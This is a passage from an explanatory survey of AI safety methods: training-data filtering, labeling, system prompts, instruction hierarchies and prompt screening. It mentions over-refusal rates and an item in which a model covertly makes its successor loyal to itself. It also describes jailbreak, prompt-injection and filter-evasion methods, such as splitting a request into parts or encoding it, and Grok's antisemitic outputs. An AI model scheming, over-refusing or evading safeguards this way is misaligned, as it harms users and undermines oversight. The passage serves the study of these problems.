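The amounts of further training in the two studies differ by a factor of more than 10,000, partly because of how the studies defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a filtered model as recovered once it predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model, which had received no extra training on such articles. Some of that recovery may come from learning how journal articles are written, which takes far less text than learning medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which a model cannot answer from knowledge of style alone.

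How easily a model relearns filtered material also depends on the subject. Medicine overlaps with a lot of ordinary writing, so a document filter leaves much of it behind and the model has less to relearn. Token filtering removes more, and Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest token-filtered model took about twice as long to recover as the document-filtered one. Suitable training text is also easier to find for some subjects than for others. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. The documents and questions behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous text to be even harder to assemble, which would make data a bigger obstacle than computing power.

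Model size has no consistent effect on how much training it takes to undo filtering in these studies. Maiwald and colleagues found that the training needed to restore the protein models rose steeply with size. Larger models learned more from each step, but they also had more lost ability to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering hardly changed, from 0.13 million for the smallest model to 0.10 million for the largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, whereas the other two studies gave larger models more. None of these models had more than 6.9 billion weights, so the trends are weak evidence about models many times larger.

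### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can use the facts it is missing, without retraining, if they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did badly without the summaries, but with the right summary in the prompt, both they and the unfiltered model did well. Filtering had removed facts about hazardous biology but not the ability to read and use a scientific text.

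Unlike filtering, circuit breaking is easy to undo by further training, but it kept models from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, which filtering did not. Combining the two methods protected against a wider range of attacks than either alone. No combination withstood further training used together with a prompt containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when the answer is in one document, but less so when an agent can find, compare and explain hundreds of papers, because a novice could not do that alone. Rathi and Radford also suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples in the prompt.

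A filtered model can be given back the knowledge it lacks, and a developer that keeps its weights private can use this weakness to limit that knowledge to researchers who need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for trusted users, such as registered scientists. Rathi and Radford propose releasing two models, a filtered one for the public and another with the subject trained back in.

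### Removing, labeling and rewriting harmful text

Early results suggested that removing toxic text from training data has drawbacks. According to Rathi and Radford, Longpre and colleagues found, in work first published in 2023, that models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at recognizing toxicity and harder to train to respond well to toxic requests.

One alternative is to keep the harmful text and label it. Suppose a share b of the corpus is harmful. A model trained on the unlabeled corpus learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

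p(text) = (1 − b) × p(text | harmless) + b × p(text | harmful)

Filtering tries to remove harmful text from the training data. Labeling keeps that text but puts a marker in front of each passage to show whether it is harmful, so that the model learns the two kinds of text separately. The developer then starts every prompt with the marker for harmless text. If the labels are accurate, the output should resemble that of a filtered model, but the model still learns what harmful text looks like.

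In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues labeled training text with scores that stood for human preferences. Maini, Goyal and colleagues report in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that models of around 100 million weights trained this way were less toxic than models that had only been fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on labeled text still learns the harmful knowledge, which someone may be able to extract. Users of an open-weight model can also choose which label to give it. Labeling is therefore better suited to preventing unwanted behavior than to withholding dangerous facts.

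Maini and colleagues compared removing harmful text with several ways of altering and keeping it. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. Each model then received the same fine-tuning, including training to refuse harmful requests, after which nearly all the models refused almost every such request. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but is known to erode refusals, and measured how many harmful requests the models fulfilled.

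| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its context and risks | 33.6% |
| With example refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, and each addition made it safer. Maini and colleagues then inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, software compares several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This reduced harmful compliance to 8.4 percent. The tag had to be present from pretraining onward. When they introduced it only in fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

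Maini and colleagues infer that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that the filtered model was worse in general, because keeping only text with a score of 0 also removes mildly sensitive history, news and medicine. The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is also modest. The later drops are larger, but they come from adding refusals and moral explanations, so they are weak evidence of what removal does by itself.

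In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with the same kind of model but varied when it began. They introduced the rewritten texts and refusals at the start of pretraining for some models and after 20 or 60 percent of it for others. They trained one more model only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the safe-only model was the least safe of the base models, and those that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the output, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had more training to link the tag to harmful content.

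The capability tests suggest that strict filtering reduces a model's general knowledge. On a set of trivia questions, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0 percent, while the model that had the rewritten texts from the start scored 12.7 percent. The timing results are harder to interpret because models that started on safety text later also saw less of it in total. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text, so the amount alone cannot explain the timing results.

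### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues filtered out writing about AI. The web contains many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to continue such text, and is then told that it is an AI assistant, might behave like the AI systems in it.

To measure misalignment, the team wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the action that goes against its developers' intentions. The unfiltered base model, taken from O'Brien and colleagues' project, scored 45 percent. A model with most text about AI removed from its training data scored 31 percent.

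Adding text worked much better. The team generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well. Mixing these into unfiltered data, at about one percent of the tokens, lowered the score to 9 percent. Documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent.

These documents covered the same situations as the scenarios, so a low score could have meant only that the model had been trained on the situations being tested. The team had therefore generated no documents for 1,503 of the scenarios. On these, the unfiltered model scored 40 percent, the filtered model 22 percent, and the model trained with good examples 6 percent. The documents about bad behavior had no effect on these scenarios.

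The differences shrank but did not disappear after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with good examples scored 9 percent and the unfiltered one 34 percent. Adding the documents only in the last one percent of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could do this without restarting training. Scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

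Choosing between two written options is very different from real behavior, and these models were too weak for realistic tests with tools. The fine-tuning data also mostly covered misuse rather than deception or power-seeking, so a commercial developer's fine-tuning might narrow the gap further.

### Whether a model must know harm to refuse it

A common argument against filtering, which Rathi and Radford trace to Jeff Wu in 2021, is that a model can decline a dangerous request only if it knows enough about the danger to recognize it. Filtering removes that knowledge, so a developer might do better to teach the model the dangerous material and then teach it how to respond.

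Rathi and Radford first tested whether their filtered medical models could still tell medical tokens from others, using a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. The filtered models were only slightly worse at this than the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models got larger. Recognizing a subject evidently takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Token removal had made the model easier to control, the opposite of what Wu's argument implies.

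Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal leaves nearly all medical words unfamiliar to the model, so it can learn a simple rule of declining when it meets such words. A document filter leaves scattered medical passages in place, which may make medical words harder to separate from familiar ones. However, the rule cannot distinguish between topics within the removed subject. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, for example. A developer who removed virology this way could train the model to decline all questions about viruses, but would struggle to make it answer the harmless ones and refuse the rest.

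The rule doesn't help with toxicity either. Insults and threats consist mostly of words that are common in harmless text, so they are not unfamiliar to the model. To recognize them, the model must have learned how people use ordinary words to hurt each other, and a toxicity filter removes the examples that teach this. Wu's argument therefore seems right about toxic text, but wrong about specialized subjects if the developer is willing to have the model refuse the whole subject.

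### Precise knowledge and propensities

This division matches the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against propensities. They looked for further evidence in models released by Maini and colleagues. The filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain toward harmful behavior than the unfiltered ones, and examples of harmful answers in the prompt could still lead them to comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to the training data, and their results were also consistent with this hypothesis.

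Taken literally, though, the hypothesis is too strong. Tice and colleagues lowered a propensity by 14 to 18 percentage points through filtering alone, and Longpre and colleagues' filtered models wrote less toxic text. A base model imitates what it has read, so removing examples of a behavior should make the behavior less common by default. But filtering does not seem to make the behavior hard to bring back, because a model needs no new facts to start insulting people again. Even the good examples that Tice and colleagues added did not protect against a known problem in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in general.

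The evidence for this narrower claim is still indirect. The biology and toxicity experiments used different corpora, model sizes and attacks, and any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. A fairer test would remove hazardous biology from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, train the same model on each, and measure how much further training it takes to restore what the filter removed.

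## Instructions placed in the prompt

Only the organization that trains a model can filter its training data. A company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't change the weights either, but it can write a system prompt. The prompt in the formula for an answer's probability then has two parts:

p(answer | system prompt, user's text, weights)

A system prompt changes how likely a model is to produce certain outputs without changing its weights or removing any capability. Suppose a model that gives advice about quarrels between neighbors insults the neighbor in 2 percent of its answers. Adding "Be courteous to everyone" to the system prompt might reduce the share to 0.1 percent (both figures are invented). The model can still write those insults, and the rate returns to 2 percent if someone deletes the sentence.

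Markers separate the system prompt from the user's message, but the network processes both as one sequence of tokens. Unlike an operating system, which blocks access to a protected file whatever the user types, a standard language model has no mechanism that enforces the system prompt. It gives the system prompt priority only to the extent that it has been trained to.

### Rules, examples and rewritten requests

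The simplest system prompt instruction is a standing rule, such as "Do not recommend doses of medicines." Clifford mentions research in which an instruction to ignore harmful requests reduced harmful outputs. A rule is short and can cover cases its writer never thought of, but it works only on models that have learned to follow instructions, which excludes base models.

A developer can also include examples in the prompt, such as several risky requests, each followed by a polite refusal. This works even on a base model, because pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns. Türkoğlu reports that examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3 to 71.2 percent. GPT-3's developers couldn't tell whether such examples taught the model new tasks or helped it recognize tasks from its training. For refusals, recognition may be enough, since a fine-tuned model has already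 learned to decline. But fifty examples of 100 tokens each add 5,000 tokens to every conversation. Users can also supply examples, including harmful answers that push the model toward compliance.

The developer can instead have a second language model rewrite the user's request before the main model sees it. The second model might turn "Why does my idiot neighbor deserve to suffer?" into "How can I settle a dispute with my neighbor?" However, the provocative wording can still mislead the second model, and a poor rewrite leads the main model to answer a question the user didn't ask.

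A milder technique, called the sandwich defense, leaves the user's message unchanged and repeats the developer's rule after it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. It made the model more likely to obey the developer but slightly reduced its general ability. They then tried several such additions on a version of the model that they had trained to rank instructions. Obedience improved less and general ability fell more, and some additions reduced both.

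### Cheap and quick to change

A system prompt requires no training run, though a 1,000-token prompt gives the model 1,000 more tokens to read in each conversation. A developer can write a new rule, try it on a few hundred test requests and put it into use the same day, then withdraw it if it fails. Developers with access to the weights can also use a prompt to try out a behavior before training it into the model.

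Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is a well-documented example of this speed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, cites Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who explained that a new system prompt can alter a model's behavior quickly without a full update. The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025, mostly through short additions to the prompt. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which the Times took as a sign of how much system prompts can change.

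### Grok in July 2025

The same week, changed instructions also caused one of the best-known failures of a deployed chatbot. On July 8, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes about a Jewish surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, Grok named Hitler.

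xAI apologized and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Late on July 7, an update to the code around the model had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed parts of the text in turn to find which lines mattered, and blamed three. The first told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third to answer like a human and stay engaging. Together, xAI concluded, these lines led Grok to put matching the earlier posts in a thread ahead of its core values, even when those posts contained hate speech.

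Before xAI gave that explanation, NPR had pointed to a different line, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI had added the line that weekend and removed it on July 8, but did not list it among the causes. xAI's account is better supported because it rests on the company's own experiments, though outsiders can't check them. On either account, a few sentences in the prompt led to Grok's antisemitic output, though none of them mentioned Jews or Hitler. The antisemitism came from what the model had learned in training and from the posts it was answering.

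The case also shows the drawback of a control that anyone with access can change in minutes. Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI had blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. A new sentence in the prompt can have as large an effect as a new set of weights, which normally goes through weeks of testing before release, so prompt changes need testing too.

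### The mixture argument

Grok's instructions were to follow the tone of the thread, but models do this to some extent even without such instructions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this tendency in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* and used it to derive a limit on what any system prompt can do.

They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad component has a small starting weight, α:

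p(text) = α × p(text | bad) + (1 − α) × p(text | good)

As the model reads a prompt, Bayes' rule updates the weights of the good and bad components. The odds of the bad component after the prompt equal its odds before, multiplied by how many times as probable the prompt is under the bad component as under the good one. If the bad component's starting weight α is 0.001, its starting odds are 1 to 999. If each sentence of the prompt is twice as probable under the bad component, each sentence doubles those odds.

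| Sentences read | Odds, bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

After ten hostile sentences, the odds are about even. A system prompt shifts the odds the other way. If it contains five sentences that each favor the good component two to one, the odds start at 1 to 31,968, and it takes fifteen hostile sentences instead of ten to make them even. Wolf and colleagues proved more generally that the length of prompt needed to misalign the model grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, so the system prompt delays the bad component but never rules it out.

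The same arithmetic applies to training that shrinks the bad component. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only about ten sentences to the number needed to reach even odds. In general, that number is roughly log(1/α) / β, where β is the average logarithm of the ratio that each sentence contributes. The bad component would be unreachable only if α were exactly zero.

The theorems depend on several assumptions. Splitting a model into components is easy, since its training text came from many sources and one can imagine a component for each. Guaranteeing that the bad component stays distinguishable from the other is much harder, because each new sentence from it must add evidence at the same average rate. Ten sentences that repeat one point would probably not double the odds ten times. The bad component must also behave badly after every possible prompt, including the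 system prompt.

Because the components can't be taken out of a real model and checked, Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights served as the good component, and a copy fine-tuned toward an unwanted trait served as the bad one. The traits were low agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The stand-ins stayed distinguishable over the lengths tested. The researchers estimated a much smaller α than in the table, between about one in 65 million and one in 10 trillion, but far stronger evidence per sentence, with β between 5 and 20. Even a β of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150 per sentence. In their main test, the chat model began to shift after roughly three sentences, and its default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

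These results fit the theory, but two models trained to be opposites are probably easier to tell apart than any components inside one model. The theorems also score only the next sentence, not whether the model would give a complete and accurate answer to a dangerous request. They prove that a misaligning prompt exists, but not that an ordinary user would find it or that a product would accept a prompt of that length. They also cover only the model, without any separate checks on its inputs or outputs. The argument is therefore good evidence that a system prompt can't guarantee behavior, but weak evidence about how often one fails.

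### How often the developer's instruction wins

In the worked example, a hostile sentence counts the same whether the developer or the user wrote it. But developers want the model to discount user text that contradicts the system prompt. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and tool, where "system" means OpenAI's own rules and "tool" means text from sources such as web pages. If a developer sets up a math tutor that must not give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer, the tutor should offer a hint instead.

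Guo and colleagues define the ranking by a procedure that starts with every possible answer and keeps those that satisfy the highest-ranking instruction. It then takes each lower-ranking instruction in order and keeps only the remaining answers that also satisfy it, ignoring the instruction if none would be left. A user can therefore narrow the set of answers the developer allows but never widen it.

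In early tests, models often failed to follow the system message when the user contradicted it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,200 tasks in which the system message and the user made incompatible demands, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The models met a demand 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time when it was given alone, but followed the system message in only 9.6 to 45.8 percent of conflicts on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" often helped, but the best result was 63.8 percent, for GPT-4o. The models also tended to favor certain kinds of demand, whichever message they came from, and rarely mentioned the conflict.

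Newer models are better at following instructions in the system prompt. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of cases. Among the twelve reported in detail, results ranged from 98.3 percent for GPT-5.4 to 60.4 percent for a version of Qwen 3. Without a conflict, the average was 96.6 percent, so part of the shortfall is ordinary error. The models stayed on permitted topics 93.8 percent of the time but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2 percent of the time.

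The difference between the two studies overstates the progress. Many of the 2026 conflicts involve an explicit prohibition, such as a word the model must never use, while the 2025 conflicts involve format, where giving the user a shorter answer is arguably sensible. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), by another team, tested eight models on formatting and style conflicts and again found mixed results. Some models favored the system message, some favored the user, and for others the position of the instruction made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight.

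The wording of the prompt also matters, and it is easy to change. McCauley and colleagues tested 99 conflicts after adding clauses to the system prompt that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. It fell to 85.0 percent when they also prescribed the exact refusal to give, but a model could then fail by refusing in its own words, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. In contrast, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites IHEval, a 2025 test in which explaining in the prompt which instructions take priority helped little. Reinforcing one specific rule may be more effective than describing a general order of authority.

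### Training models to rank instructions

A developer with access to the weights can train the model to follow the ranking. For *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and left the lower-ranking message blank. During training, an attacking model filled in the blank and revised its message based on the responses of the model being trained. A short program checked whether each answer followed the rule, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that did. The rules were deliberately easy to follow, so a failure would reflect a wrong choice between instructions rather than a lack of skill.

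Across 16 tests, the trained GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1 percent of the time, up from 84.1 percent before training. This improvement made the system prompt a stronger control. With a safety policy in the prompt, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, although the training tasks contained no judgments about dangerous topics. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to try to make the models break their rules, with bonuses for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

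The training lowered the model's win rate on ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71 to 66 percent. A model can also learn to refuse whenever it sees a word like "password", so the team added harmless requests that looked forbidden to the training data. Without them, the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations dropped from 0.773 to 0.613.

Other teams have tried different training signals. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about how instructions relate before following them, using prompts half of which contained a conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) used DPO on 9,544 artificial conflicts. In one, the system message instructs the model to put the user's message inside a pair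 of tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred answer treats the user's instruction only as text to be processed.

The NVIDIA-led team measured each model's performance under conflict as a share of its performance without one. On realistic tasks unlike the training examples, the training raised this share by 34.3 percentage points for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights and by 19.4 points for a Gemma model with 12 billion. Average scores on conflict-free tasks changed by less than two points. The team did not test attacks designed against the trained models.

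Guo and colleagues did run such a test, holding their trained model fixed while they used reinforcement learning to improve an attacking model against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed as it trained. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are much lower. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in August 2026 about 0.05 percent of automated attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions succeeded, compared with 3.77 percent when the hostile text arrived through a tool, for example in a web page or an email. Even at a 0.05 percent success rate, an attacker who could make 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

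## Screening prompts before the model answers

A system prompt works only if the model follows it. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that can add a separate check that stops some requests before they reach the model. This screening can take very little compute, but it has to predict from the request alone what the model would write and what the user would do with it. The request often doesn't contain enough information to predict either.

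### From a blocklist match to a refusal

Screening software usually checks a prompt against a blocklist first, because this takes less computation than running a classifier. A match can block the prompt immediately or mark it for a closer look. A classifier then scores the prompt, for example from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the developer sets thresholds that determine what the software does with it. The software might pass prompts that score below 0.5, add a warning to those between 0.5 and 0.9, and refuse anything higher.

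| Prompt | Blocklist | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a program that has frozen? | Match on "kill" | 0.02 | Pass |
| How can I get back at my ex? | No match | 0.62 | Pass with a warning |
| Write a message threatening my ex. | No match | 0.95 | Refuse |

The blocklist alone would have stopped the one clearly harmless prompt and passed the other two.

Setting the thresholds involves the same trade-off as in data filtering. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested many settings on a collection of attacks and on ordinary conversations. They chose those that caught the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on wrongful refusals, such as 5 percent of single questions from a public collection of chats. Their first prototype, which put safety ahead of convenience, refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's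 chat service, a rate that would make a product nearly unusable.

### Harmless prompts with harmful answers

Even a screen that recognized every toxic prompt would not prevent all toxic answers, because models also write toxic text in response to non-toxic prompts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and had five language models continue the first half. They scored the results with Perspective API and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for 48 percent of the non-toxic prompts, and GPT-3 did so for 50 percent. Some of the non-toxic prompts that led every model to write something toxic ended with an opening quotation mark. When the researchers prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords, its share fell only from 48 to 43 percent.

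A user who asks once runs a much smaller risk. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a single continuation per prompt, and 4.2 percent of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries would be

1 − 0.958²⁵ ≈ 0.66

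Gehman and colleagues found 48 percent instead of 66, probably because some prompts are much riskier than others. However, the two studies used different samples of prompts and scored them years apart.

The toxicity of an output depends on the model as well as the prompt. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave the same non-toxic prompts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The base model scored 20.33 percent for toxicity, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 2.58 percent. (They describe the figure as an average score over many outputs, so it isn't comparable with the 48 percent for GPT-2.) A screen that checks only the prompt would treat both models alike. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, found a correlation of 0.49 between the toxicity of prompts and of their continuations,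 so the prompt's toxicity accounts for only about a quarter (0.49 squared) of the variation in the continuation's.

Chance also affects how a model responds to a prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), researchers ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" through GPT-2 100 times. Most of the stories had a negative tone, but some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average tone became positive, but many stories were still negative.

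### Harmful prompts with harmless answers

The opposite mismatch is more common, since most prompts that look malicious get a safe answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. About 53 percent of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66 percent of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious request. The prompt and answer labels agreed in 50.46 percent of cases, compared with about 47 percent expected from unrelated labels at these frequencies.

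The dangerous prompts also varied by model. In total, 509 prompts led to a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 did so for all seven. A developer who tuned a prompt screen to one model's failures would therefore have to recheck it after switching models.

The agreement figure makes prompt screening look worse than it is. More than four-fifths of the prompts labeled malicious got that label for trying to override the model's instructions, not for requesting harmful content, so an answer would often have contained little harm. When the safe answer was a refusal, the user would have lost almost nothing if a screen had refused first.

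In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators at Microsoft wrote prompts covering four kinds of harm at several levels of severity, sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off, and rated the prompt and the answer separately. They rated 141 of the 1,250 answers harmful to some degree. A screen that flagged exactly the prompts they had rated harmful would have caught those behind 109 of the harmful answers, or 77.3 percent. But only 12.8 percent of the flagged prompts led to a harmful answer.

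The other 32 harmful answers followed prompts rated completely safe, usually because the model added harmful detail that nobody had requested. Of these, 29 were at the lowest level of harm and none was at the highest. In this sample, a prompt screen would have missed these 32 answers and caught all of the worst ones, but it would also have flagged hundreds of exchanges that ended safely. These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where far fewer prompts are harmful.

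### Why meaning is hard to police

Sometimes the wording of a request does not show whether it is harmful, because the harm lies in its purpose. The question "When does my neighbor leave for work?" could come from someone with a parcel to deliver or from a burglar. People can also word the same request in many ways, or split it into parts that each look harmless.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that better classifiers cannot fully solve such problems. They distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on listed words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. Software can always check for a listed word, but checking meaning is harder, especially when the text includes a computer program. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general procedure can work out what every possible program does from its text. The theorem assumes unlimited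 memory, which no real computer has, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that detecting malicious software is still difficult in practice.

They next argue that a filter on answers would have to allow everything or nothing if it applied its rule consistently. A text keeps its meaning when put into a code that the reader can undo, so a filter that forbids the text should also forbid every coded version. But the filter has no information about which codes the user knows, so any harmless-looking text might be a forbidden one in code. The argument requires a model that can carry out any coding instruction without error, which models in 2023 often couldn't do.

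A person can also evade a filter by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts, asking for each in a separate conversation, and combining the answers. If the filter checks each conversation separately, even a perfectly accurate one would allow every part. But the person must already know which parts to request and how they fit together, so the method is less useful to a novice than to an expert.

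These arguments rule out a perfect filter, but they give no estimate of how often a good one fails. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful outputs as a security problem and manage them with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

### A theorem about fast filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more precise result about prompt screening. In the paper's setting, a developer puts a filter in front of a powerful model that the developer does not trust. While building the filter, the developer may send the model any prompts and study the answers. Once in use, the filter works without full access to the model's weights and design. It must let ordinary prompts through and run significantly faster than the model.

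The speed condition is realistic, because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would double the total for every answer. Ball and colleagues add that a developer with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but need a long computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The puzzle's creator chooses the length of that computation. Plausible candidates exist, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.

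Under these conditions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. These harmful prompts still make the model produce harmful output.

The theorem proves that such models exist, so there can be no general guarantee that a fast filter can protect every model. It does not show that any commercial model is one of them or that every deployed filter fails. Ball and colleagues accept that the behavior of the model in their proof may be "contrived", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a reason to keep testing filters, but it isn't evidence about how well any particular filter works. A companion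 theorem gives a similar limit for filters that check answers, in cases where the harm of an answer is very hard to assess.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly tested practical system is Anthropic's. Sharma and colleagues started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used these lists to write example requests and answers. The researchers then had the examples translated, paraphrased and disguised, so that classifiers trained on them would learn to recognize a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording. When the rules change, the developer can edit the lists and generate new examples.

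One classifier screened the prompt. A second checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it at any token. The second classifier is not an input-time method, but comparing results with and without it shows how much the prompt screen contributes. On a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, about 14 percent of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from screening the prompt, and checking the answer stopped three-quarters of the attacks that still got through.

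The system was also tested on a separate set of computer-generated attacks of kinds left out of the training data. It refused 14 percent of them without classifiers and more than 95 percent with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

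Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden area. But this prototype refused 44 percent of traffic. These people did not attack the later version with the low refusal rate, so the study didn't show that a single system could both resist their attacks and refuse little traffic.

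### Why the classifier reads both sides

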